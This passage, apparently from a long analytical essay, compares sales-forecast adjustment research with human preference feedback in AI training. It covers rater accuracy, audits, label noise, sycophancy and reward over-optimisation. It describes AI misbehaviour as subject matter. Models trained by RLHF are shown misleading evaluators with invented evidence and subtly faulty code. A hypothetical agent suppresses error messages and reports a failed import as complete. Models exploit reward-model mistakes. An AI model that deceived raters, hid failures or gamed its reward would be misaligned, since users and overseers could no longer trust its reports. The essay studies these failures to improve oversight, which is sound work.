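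Neither Hosking and colleagues nor OpenAI measured how often each kind of judgement was right, so their evidence doesn't test the prediction. A direct test would have people rate answers already known to be right or wrong, then compare the accuracy of each kind of judgement with chance. If 90 of 100 answers are good, someone clicking at random will be right about 90% of the time with a thumbs-up and only 10% of the time with a thumbs-down, even though the skill is the same. Even if criticism did better than approval in such a test, the reason would probably differ from forecasting, where optimism about sales mainly makes upward adjustments less accurate. Without that comparison, the planners' success with downward adjustments is not a good reason to give a thumbs-down extra weight in training.

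## Judging answers without seeing the outcome

Sales planners find out within weeks whether an adjustment helped, while people who rate AI answers often never learn which answer was right. This difference matters a great deal only if planners learn from their results.

### What forecasters learn from results

Lim and O'Connor (1995), in *Judgemental adjustment of initial forecasts*, ran three experiments in which people made a forecast, saw a statistical one and could then revise their own. Participants struggled to give their own forecasts less weight than the statistical ones, and this got worse over time. Decision support didn't improve their results.

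The prize may have encouraged this stubbornness. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* notes that the experimenters used "winner takes all" incentives. Someone who submits the statistical forecast unchanged will be fairly accurate but will rarely come first, so a bold forecast can have a better chance of winning.

Company records don't have this problem. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, went back to the Dutch-based pharmaceutical company whose managers in 37 countries could change head office's forecasts. They defined a big loss as an adjustment that more than doubled the error. If the system forecasts 500 units, the manager raises this to 515 and the company sells 490, the error grows from 10 units to 25, which is a big loss. About a quarter of more than 18,000 adjustments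 were big losses. The published counts show what managers did with the same product a month later:

| Previous month | Next adjustment was very large | Next adjustment was a big loss | Effect of next adjustment on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big loss | 30% | 33% | +14.2% |
| Any other result | 23% | 23% | −1.7% |

("Very large" means in the top quarter, after allowing for how much each product's system forecasts varied.)

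Managers also tended to err in the same direction again. Someone who had just forecast far too high was more likely to make another large increase. Petropoulos and colleagues found no evidence that this was because managers wanted spare stock, expected their luck to even out or had misjudged the timing of a real event. They concluded that managers were acting on unreliable information and kept relying on it after the results contradicted it.

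The evidence that the losses made managers bolder is weaker. When the system forecast is accurate, the needed change is small, so even an ordinary adjustment can double the error. A manager who habitually adds 50 units to a system forecast that is usually off by no more than 15 will have one big loss after another without reacting to any of them. The system's errors were slightly smaller than average in the months before a big loss, and smaller still after two in a row. The records are therefore better evidence that managers failed to learn from bad results than that bad results changed their behaviour.

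Petropoulos and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the company had intervened after each big loss. Ignoring the manager's next adjustment would have removed the 14.2% increase in error. Halving the adjustment would have left the error 3.5% below the system's, so even these adjustments contained some useful information. Nobody tried either rule on working managers, who might have responded by asking for larger changes.

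A single outcome is hard to learn from because so much of it is chance. Niu and Harvey (2022) measured this in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*. They showed people ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country, asked them to forecast the next year's figure, and repeated this for 20 countries. One group saw the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts, and the other never did.

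Over the first ten countries, people forecast inflation 0.39 percentage points too high without feedback and 0.20 points too high with it. Most of the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. But feedback also made forecasts more erratic, which offset the improvement, so the average error was about 0.9 points in both groups. Niu and Harvey suspect that seeing the outcomes made the series look more volatile, and that people then tried to imitate the volatility.

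Feedback that replaces some of the bias forecasters share with random error can improve their combined forecast even if no individual becomes more accurate. The same could hold for preference labels, although Niu and Harvey tested only numerical forecasts.

### A feedback scheme that helped

Forecasters seldom get feedback more systematic than the latest outcome. Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to record the reason for every adjustment and hold a review after large errors. In their survey, 69% of companies said they recorded reasons, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

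The pharmaceutical company tried something more ambitious. In September 2007 it brought managers to head office, showed them statistics on how they changed forecasts and how accurate the results were, and explained how the forecasting software worked. Legerstee and Franses (2011), in *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, compared the forecasts of 21 managers over the preceding year with those they made in the following three months:

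| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of adjustment, relative to the system forecast | 27.5% | 20.2% |
| Share of forecasts raised | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| Share of forecasts left alone | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Change in average error due to adjustments, in units | +10 | −70 |

The managers had been making the forecasts slightly worse, but afterwards they improved them. The change in error fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the gain was much smaller when Legerstee and Franses measured errors relative to sales. However, the managers who reduced their adjustments most also tended to improve most, which suggests the change in habits contributed to the improvement.

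The study had no control group and couldn't separate the effect of the statistics from that of the training. Three autumn months may also differ from a full year for other reasons. The company was then taken over and many of the managers left, so nobody could check whether the improvement lasted. Still, these managers had been seeing their sales results every month for years, and they changed after someone summarised their habits.

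Raters of AI answers usually get neither the results nor the summary. Practice alone may make them overconfident. In Niu and Harvey's experiment, people who never saw an outcome gave their forecasts a 56% chance of being close for the first ten countries and 60% for the next ten, although their forecasts hadn't improved. Those who had seen outcomes stayed just under 50%.

### Wrong answers that convince

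Researchers can measure raters' accuracy by giving them tasks with a correct answer that only the researchers know. The best-known experiment of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They tested two small models before and after reinforcement learning. One answered questions about long stories, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs.

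Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the story in front of them. Ten students with experience of Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Training made people approve of more answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. Wen and colleagues then looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

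| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|
| Stories, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements on the same kind of task | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators worked at least as long as before, using the full three minutes on the stories both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator thought of. One such program failed nearly three-quarters of the benchmark's own tests.

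Two years later, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found serious faults. The reward model for the story task wasn't given the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. The language model was given only the opening of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Because it couldn't learn to be right, it could raise its score only by being more persuasive. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

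Chandna and colleagues repeated the training based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time with full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original training. They also used a newer model, but it learned very little when they cut the stories short again. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retest the programming task.

The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. They are more informative about an extreme case in which the judge who supplies the reward cannot check the answer. Training on that judge's rewards produced arguments that also fooled people who could check the answer but had only three minutes. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute how much misleading occurs when the judge and the model both have the information they need.

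### Raters who see only part of the record

A rater can reason correctly and still reward the wrong thing if part of the evidence is missing. Leon Lang and colleagues analysed this problem mathematically in 2024. Here the system has access to information that the rater can't see, which is the reverse of the hospital notes case, where the person had information that the system lacked.

Suppose two versions of an AI agent each try to import 1,000 customer records into a database, and both lose 50. The first reports "950 records imported, 50 failed". The second switches off error messages and reports "Import complete". A rater who sees only the reports will reasonably prefer the second, because clean reports usually follow successful imports. But the second agent did no better, and its user won't know to recover the missing records.

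Now suppose the agent succeeds in 80 of every 100 jobs. At first it reports 18 of the 20 failures and misses two, so raters see 82 reports of success, about 98% of them true. If training on the raters' preferences teaches the agent to hide every failure, they will see 100 reports of success, 80% of them true. The apparent success rate rises from 82% to 100%, while the real rate stays at 80%.

Adding more raters or asking them to concentrate harder wouldn't help, because they would still see the same report. The developer has to show them more, such as the number of records in the database after the import, or have a program check that number. If raters can't tell whether a job went well, the same preference can also reward an agent for spending time on displays of thoroughness that the user doesn't need.

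### When experts judge research proposals

Some judgements have no answer that anyone could look up. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collects experienced AI safety researchers' preferences within 92 pairs of proposals for experiments. Such choices matter because a poor initial direction can waste months of work, but nobody runs both experiments to find out which was better. Anthropic explains that human judgement has to serve as the correct answer on tasks like this, even though people often disagree.

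Baig and colleagues estimate that a researcher would agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. The researchers had first discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, and *TASTE* kept only labels in which they reported strong confidence, so two researchers would presumably agree less often on an ordinary pair of proposals.

Agreement of 77% is consistent with different levels of accuracy. If every label is right, a researcher is right 77% of the time. If the labels and the researcher are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each is right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. If researchers tend to overrate fashionable topics, both could be much less accurate than that. The discussion stage makes accuracy harder to judge, because people who discuss a disagreement may settle on the better answer or on the more forceful colleague's.

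The effort may also have been too small. One commenter calculated that reading and discussion took about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. A funding committee might take much longer, though many annotators spend less time.

Language models did worse than the researchers, and the best one matched the labels 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, coin tosses would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 attempts out of 20, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. On this evidence, a developer who wants better judgements of research ideas can't simply replace the experts with a model.

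### AI critiques for human raters

Developers could instead keep the human judge and add an AI assistant that drafts a verdict or points out possible mistakes. Wen and colleagues list several kinds of help that researchers have tried, including critiques, generated test cases and debates between models. They note that most studies of these methods hadn't checked whether the help works on subtle, misleading errors, where raters need it most.

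New information can change people's minds without making them more accurate. In a 2011 study by Ayton and colleagues, which Niu and Harvey describe, 50 Turkish students predicted the results of English football matches. They then saw some half-time scores and predicted again. The scores influenced their predictions, but 62.5% of predictions were correct without the scores and 60% with them.

Even a rise in accuracy can be misleading. Imagine that raters judge 100 answers as right or wrong, with the help of an AI critique that reaches the correct verdict on 80 of them:

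| Raters | Correct where the critique is right (of 80) | Correct where it is wrong (of 20) | Total correct | Agree with the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the critique | 56 | 14 | 70 | 62 |
| Defer to the critique | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |
| Check the critique | 74 | 13 | 87 | 81 |

The raters in the second row have improved by ten points, but they are no more accurate than the critique alone, so the developer gains nothing by paying them. They have also lost most of their ability to spot the critique's mistakes. A model trained on their labels would learn those mistakes, which would appear to have human approval. The raters in the third row are worth paying. A study that reported only total accuracy would show that both groups had benefited, and one that reported only agreement would rank them in the wrong order.

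To tell these cases apart, a developer can ask the rater for a verdict, show them the critique, and then ask for a final verdict. The two verdicts and the correct answer form the same kind of record as a forecast adjustment, and the change in accuracy is the value added by the critique. Some of the critiques need to be wrong, because otherwise a rater who agrees with all of them gets a perfect score.

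Whether raters judge an answer before or after seeing the critique may affect the result. Lim and O'Connor's participants made their own forecast first and then gave the statistical one too little weight, whereas planners who start with the system forecast may stay too close to it. Asking raters for a verdict first could make them defend that verdict, so the developer should also test a group that sees the critique from the start.

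### Audits with known answers

The remaining difficulty is getting correct answers. One option is to mix items with known answers into raters' normal work without telling raters which ones they are. These audit items could be math problems with proven solutions, programs with thorough tests, or reports on jobs for which the developer has the complete log.

The simplest way to measure the value raters add is to compare their accuracy with that of whatever the developer would use without them. If an AI judge is right on 80 of 100 audit items and the raters are right on 84, the raters have added four percentage points. But a difference this small could be due to chance. If the two disagreed on 20 items and the raters were right on 12 of those, coin flips would do at least that well about one time in four, so the developer needs many more items before deciding whether the raters are worth their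 cost.

Audit scores can also show how much weight each rater deserves. If raters make independent mistakes and there are two possible verdicts, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is

w = ln( p / (1 − p) )

This weight is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time, 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, and zero for one who guesses. One rater with 90% accuracy should therefore outvote five with 60% accuracy. Like the best multiplier for forecast adjustments, these weights depend on past accuracy and need updating.

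The wrong answers in an audit should come from the current model. Many of Wen and colleagues' evaluators rejected wrong answers from the untrained model but accepted those from the trained one, so an audit using the untrained model's answers would have overstated the evaluators' reliability. Raters who see only part of a record in their normal work should see the same part in the audit, while the developer scores them against the rest. Otherwise the audit will miss failures like the hidden import errors.

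A developer could then test feedback more cleanly than the pharmaceutical company did by giving a random half of the raters a regular summary of their audit results. The summary should describe habits, such as accepting long wrong answers more often than short ones, because a bare list of mistakes may not help much. Niu and Harvey's review of earlier experiments found that people rarely learn to combine more than two or three clues from outcomes alone, and one explanation is that they can't tell from an outcome which clue to weigh differently. New audit items would show whether the informed raters had become more accurate or had only memorised the old answers.

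Audits work best on tasks where a program can often check the answers too, so these tasks need audits least. A rater who is good at spotting faulty code may be poor at judging advice about a divorce. For some open-ended judgements, a developer can wait for evidence. *Proof of Time*, a benchmark for judging scientific ideas, gives models only evidence from before a cut-off date and scores their judgements against later citations and peer-review awards. The same design could test human raters, but citations partly measure popularity, so a rater could score well by predicting which ideas will be popular.

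## What training on corrections removes and what it keeps

In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published an analysis of 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's judgements, not the correct diagnoses, from the same scores. Most of the equations were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

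*Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* (Karlinsky Shichor, 2018) describes two similar results from 1971. Dawes found that a simple formula with three inputs (an entrance test, undergraduate grades and the quality of the undergraduate college) predicted graduate students' ratings better than an admissions committee that had used the same inputs. Wiggins and Kohen asked students to forecast other students' first-year grades from ten facts about each one. A model of those forecasts was more accurate than the forecasts themselves.

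An equation that copies a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person because people are inconsistent. Someone who reads the same file on Monday and Friday may judge it differently, whereas the equation always gives the same answer. But the equation also leaves out anything the person knew that wasn't among its inputs.

Suppose a judge's consistent mistakes produce a mean squared error of 16, and inconsistency adds another 9, for a total of 25. A model of the judge reproduces the consistent mistakes but not the inconsistency, so its error is 16. If the judge also has private information, and ignoring it adds 4, the model's error is 20, which is still lower than the judge's. If ignoring it adds 16, the model's error is 32 and the judge is more accurate. The model is therefore more accurate only if the judge's inconsistency adds more error than ignoring the private information does.

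A reward model is also a model of judges, because developers fit it to annotators' choices and not to outcomes. It can't reproduce an annotator's accidental click, because nothing in the two answers predicts it. It also loses facts that an annotator looked up but that don't appear in the text. It keeps the habits, good and bad, that annotators share and that can be predicted from the answers.

### A model of each salesperson

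Karlinsky Shichor tested this idea at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. Its salespeople priced each quote, often after talking to the client on the phone. She fitted a separate model to each salesperson's past profit margins, using variables such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the client's identity.

For eight working days, the company's software randomly selected incoming quotes and showed salespeople the price their own model recommended. They could accept it or keep their original price. The experiment covered more than 2,000 quotes with 4,243 items. Gross profit per item was $9.53 higher when the salesperson saw a recommendation. Karlinsky Shichor extrapolates this to about $1.3 million a year, but eight days is a short basis for an annual estimate.

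The salespeople seldom followed the recommendations, so the experiment didn't test full automation. A simulation tested it instead, using estimates of how likely clients were to accept different prices. Using the models for every quote raised expected profit by 5.3%. Using them for most quotes, but keeping the salesperson's price in some cases depending on how far it was from the model's, raised it by 6.8%. People were most useful for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

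Combining several salespeople's models also worked better than using the best salesperson's model for everything. A reward model has a similar advantage because developers train it on many annotators' judgments. But the aluminium models had to repeat familiar pricing decisions, whereas developers use a reward model to push a language model towards answers that annotators may never have seen.

### Random label error

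Suppose a share p of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and each label has an independent probability e of being reversed. The share of labels that favour A is then

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Errors at rate e multiply the observed preference's distance from one half by 1 − 2e. The preference keeps its direction as long as e is below one half.

Suppose 60% of labels would favor one option if there were no errors, and random error flips a fraction e of the labels. If e is 0.25, the observed share falls to 55%. It takes about 100 labels to put 60% two standard errors above one half, and about 400 to do the same for 55%. For close comparisons, random error multiplies the number of labels needed by roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)², which is 4 when e is 0.25 and 25 when e is 0.4. This makes feedback more expensive, but a developer can compensate by buying more labels.

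*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping up to half of the labels. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers for DeBERTa, while the larger Gemma-2-2B reached that point at 33%. The share of pairs that the models ranked correctly didn't track this decline, so a developer who monitored only accuracy could miss it.

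At a 50% swap rate, the labels contained no information, but the scores still tended to rise with length. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the original labels, although the paper appears to use a different type of correlation for each figure. Noise can therefore leave a model relying more on superficial features, even though the noise is not biased toward any particular answer.

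Random errors can also distort priorities if they are more common for some qualities than for others. Suppose people care equally about accuracy and style, so that being better on either one deserves a score advantage of 2. Suppose also that accuracy is harder to judge, so 40% of labels are reversed on pairs that differ in accuracy, against 10% on pairs that differ in style. A reward model trained on these labels would learn an advantage of about 0.3 for accuracy and 1.4 for style, and so would value style more than four times as much as accuracy, even though the raters value them equally.

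### A bias that most raters share

Now let q be an answer's quality, and suppose that raters add a bonus b to any answer that flatters the user. If f is 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[q_A − q_B + b(f_A − f_B)]))

The scores that fit these choices best are q + bf, so the reward model learns the bonus along with the quality.

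Suppose an honest answer has a quality of 2, a flattering one has 1.5, and b is 0.8. The flattering answer then scores 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 and wins 57% of the labels. Collecting more labels reduces the uncertainty in this result without correcting the error.

Training reinforces the flattering answer whenever raters' bonus for flattery exceeds the 0.5 loss in quality. Even if only 70% of raters add a bonus of 0.8 and the rest add nothing, the flattering answer gets about 51.5% of the labels.

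*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that a shared bias may also be concentrated in the kinds of prompt where the raters' condition affects their judgement. The bias could then look harmless when averaged over the whole dataset.

Training on the scores can turn a slight bias in the labels into a common behaviour. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original version. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the original model gives the flattering answer 20% of the time and the honest one 80%, the results are:

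| Strength β | Flattering answers | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 25% | 2.08 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 53% | 2.16 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.25 | 1.58 |

The score keeps rising while the quality falls. The effect also depends on how often the original model flattered. If it had done so in one answer in 1,000, even the strongest training in the table would have raised the rate to only about 2%.

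*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves a general version of this result and measures how often the problem arises. For each question in which the user suggests a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

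They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies increased the rate of agreement with the user's mistake on questions where agreement scored higher, and reduced it on the rest. Stronger optimisation is therefore harmful only where the reward model favours the wrong answer.

### Over-optimisation of reward models

Even without a shared bias, a reward model can cause trouble, because choosing the answer with the highest score also selects for answers that the model overrates. Suppose 100 answers to a prompt vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the quality plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. The best answer will typically be about 2.5 above average in quality. The highest-scoring answer will score about 3.5 above average, but only half of that, about 1.8, will be quality,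 and the rest will be error.

Random mistakes in labels become fixed mistakes in the reward model once its training ends. The language model encounters the same mistakes throughout its own training and can learn to exploit them. Lambert gives the example of a model repeating rare words because they happen to raise its score. When the highest scores come mostly from these mistakes, further optimisation makes the answers worse.

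Researchers first measured this systematically in 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised answers against the smaller ones. The large model's scores for those answers rose at first and later fell. In the same year, Bai and colleagues split a set of human preference labels in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one to train a language model and the other to check it. According to Lambert, after about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first reward model's scores no longer carried over to the second's.

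DPO has the same problem, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises evidence that larger reward models give better results. The size of the language model being trained mattered little in the early experiments, but these covered only two sizes.

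Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In their theory, the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the trained model has moved from the original. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no more improvement and risks making the answers worse. Doubling the number of labels raises log M by only 0.7, so it justifies very little extra optimisation.

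They tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and three much smaller reward models trained on its choices. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, then used the small models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The predicted curve, based on √log M, fitted the results well, although for the smallest model a curve based on log M fitted almost equally well. If the improvement were proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%.

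The trend persisted when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, as expected if random error mainly raises the number of labels needed. But the experiment provides little evidence about shared bias, because Aouad and colleagues treated the large reward model's scores as the truth. If that model overvalued long answers, longer answers would have counted as better.

### Shrinking adjustments and limiting optimisation

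A company can shrink its planners' adjustments when they are too large. The closest equivalent in AI training is the penalty for moving away from the original model. Halving every score has the same effect as halving β, and it doesn't change which answer scores highest. In the flattery example, halving the scores would cut flattering answers from 83% to 53%, but it would also weaken the push towards better answers on prompts where the reward model is right.

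The company records contain the same trade-off. Fildes and colleagues tested several corrections in the working paper behind *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. They estimated the corrections on about 80% of each company's data and tested them on the rest. One simply halved every adjustment. Another used past results to estimate separate weights for the system forecast and the adjustment, for each company and direction. The average percentage errors (MAPE) were:

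| Forecast | Manufacturers, increases | Manufacturers, cuts | Retailer, increases | Retailer, cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System forecast | 32.3% | 52.6% | 30.3% | 35.2% |
| Full adjustment | 42.5% | 29.8% | 47.7% | 23.6% |
| Half the adjustment | 38.1% | 49.3% | 38.5% | 27.8% |
| Estimated weights | 32.9% | 28.6% | 27.4% | 18.9% |

Halving the adjustments made forecasts more accurate for increases, which were usually too large, but less accurate for cuts, which were mostly about right. The 49.3% error for the manufacturers' halved cuts looks too high, because on the same set of cases the error after halving can't exceed the average of the errors with and without the adjustment, which is 41.2%. The researchers removed extreme cases before averaging, which may explain the discrepancy. Halving also made the retailer's cuts less accurate, but those figures don't have this discrepancy.

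The estimated weights worked better because they treated increases and decreases separately. For the manufacturers' increases, they only brought the MAPE back to about the level of the system forecast, but they cut the median error to 18.9%, from 21.0% for the system forecast and 21.7% for the full adjustments. Accuracy improved much more for the retailer's increases, though some of what the correction removed was probably safety stock.

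Davydenko and colleagues let the correction vary with the size of the adjustment. Using 7,544 forecasts from a second consumer-goods distributor, they fitted a curve that predicted the remaining error from the adjustment. To make products comparable, they first divided the error and the adjustment by the usual error of that product's system forecast. On later data, the curve reduced the MAPE from 25.6% to 22.2%. By their relative measure, the planners' adjustments alone had reduced the system's errors by about 7%, and the corrected forecasts reduced them by about 16%.

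Debiasing also worked in Fildes and colleagues' 2025 analysis of six company datasets, so the result isn't limited to one company. All these methods need recent outcomes. Fildes and colleagues also warned in 2006 that planners may put less effort into their forecasts if they know a formula will change them.

### Subtracting a known bias from the reward

A developer could subtract only the estimated bonus for flattery from the score, which would be equivalent to correcting only the upward adjustments. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with users' false beliefs. In the flattery example, that penalty is 0.3, the gap between the two scores, and it would keep flattering answers at the original 20%. To rank the answers by quality, the developer would have to subtract the full 0.8.

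The paper doesn't test its own penalty. It cites experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the score reduced sycophancy when a program chose the best of several answers. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The developer must also know which users' beliefs are false, or the penalty would discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right.

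Removing a length bias raises a similar problem. If longer answers win partly because they are more complete, subtracting their whole score advantage would penalise completeness. Separating the effect of length from that of completeness requires pairs with a known right answer, like those in RM-Bench. Khorasani and colleagues' training method includes a correction for length, but the gain from that correction alone is unknown.

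### Repairs for random error

Other methods correct for reversed labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes robust DPO, which replaces the usual training loss with

[(1 − e) × loss for the label as given − e × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

The training loss measures how badly the model's prediction fits a label. If each label is reversed with probability e, we can weight the losses for the given label and its reverse so that their sum, averaged over many labels, equals the loss for the correct label. When e is 0.2, the weights are 1.33 for the given label and −0.33 for its reverse. The guide suggests that e is usually between 0.05 and 0.2.

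The developer needs to know the error rate e, but not which labels are wrong. If two raters make independent errors at rate e, they will disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the pairs, or 32% when e is 0.2. The developer can therefore estimate e from how often raters disagree, without knowing any correct answers, although the estimate will be too high if some raters have different tastes.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) instead uses a symmetric loss, in which the values for a label and its reverse always add up to the same constant. Random reversals then multiply the differences in loss between models by 1 − 2e but don't change which model fits best, so the developer doesn't need to know e. The tests include an artificial task in which the better of two images is the one with the higher handwritten digit. This is a clean way to study reversed labels,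 but the task is much easier than judging advice.

These methods can make a shared bias worse. In the flattery example, all the raters reported their true preferences, and 57% of the labels favoured the flattering answer. If a developer wrongly assumes that 20% of the labels are reversed, robust DPO treats the true preference as 62%. This raises the flattering answer's advantage from 0.3 to about 0.5.

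Weighting raters by reliability has the same weakness if the developer measures reliability by agreement with other raters. If seven of ten raters favour flattering answers, the three who don't will look unreliable and lose influence. Weights based on audit scores avoid this if the audit includes flattering wrong answers.

A developer can also average several reward models, much as a company can average a model's forecast with a manager's. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces over-optimisation. Averaging works best when the models make different mistakes. Models trained on the same labels will probably share the raters' bias, so averaging won't remove it.

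### Asking people about fewer cases

Human judgement is expensive, so it makes sense to use it where it adds most. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label every pair in a dataset, trained a reward model on those labels, and ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's label. Where it agreed strongly, GPT-4o's label usually matched the human one. The method automatically reversed the labels with which the reward model disagreed most strongly, and people labelled pairs from the uncertain region next to these.

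The researchers then trained a new reward model on the human labels and GPT-4o's most reliable ones, and repeated the process several times. They counted each human label more than once so that the much larger number of AI labels wouldn't outweigh the human ones.

On HH-RLHF, people labelled 6% of the pairs, and agreement with the original human labels on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a dataset of summaries, people labelled 7%, and agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs improved agreement only slightly.

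Xu and colleagues next used the final reward model to label each whole dataset and trained language models on the results. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared their answers with those of a model that had received no preference training:

| Source of the labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
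| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The reward model's labels produced slightly better results than the human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the removal of noisy and biased labels, and Goldberg's finding about clinicians fits the explanation about noise. But the difference is only about two points, and an AI judge may prefer the results of labels that came partly from another AI.

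The method doesn't need known outcomes, which makes it easier to use than the forecasting corrections but leaves no way to check whether the people were right. If GPT-4o labels an honest answer as better and most people prefer a flattering one, the method may treat GPT-4o's label as a mistake, replace it with the human label and count that label several times.

Zalando could use predicted profit to choose which of its managers' prices to keep, and the filter for hospital notes checked edits against the patient's record. A developer who wants to select preference labels by their value needs a similar check. Audits could provide one by showing which kinds of question people get right more often than the AI does. The developer could then keep human labels only for those questions.

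## Objections to reasoning from forecasts to feedback

The case for applying the forecasting record to AI feedback is an argument in four steps:

1. People who adjust a forecast and people who judge an AI's answer are both reviewing a machine's output, with partial knowledge and mixed motives.
2. The regularities in forecasting records come from that situation and not from anything peculiar to sales.
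3. Training takes people's corrections largely at face value.
4. Training data will therefore contain similar errors.

The claim about training is roughly right, although developers discard some labels and limit how far they optimise. Fernandes and colleagues note that researchers consider human feedback the gold standard for judging many kinds of generated text. The claim that the regularities come from the situation is harder to defend. If planners' mistakes were specific to sales, people who overrule hiring tests, risk scores or medical AI shouldn't make similar ones.

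### People and AI on other tasks

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a planner does with a forecast.

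On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the result depended heavily on which one that was:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People were better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
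| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |

(Differences are in standard deviations. The last one could be due to chance.)

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks on which an AI was right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of bird photographs correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

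Two years later, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

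Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer review came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not that adding a person gives better results than the AI alone.

Some combinations of people and models are more accurate than either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports this result for mixed groups, based on more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic cases. People and AI models made different mistakes, which cancelled out when their diagnoses were combined. Similarly, averaging a manager's forecast with a model's worked better than letting the manager revise the model's forecast freely. People can therefore have useful knowledge and still lower accuracy when they make the final decision.

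### Overruling hiring tests and risk scores

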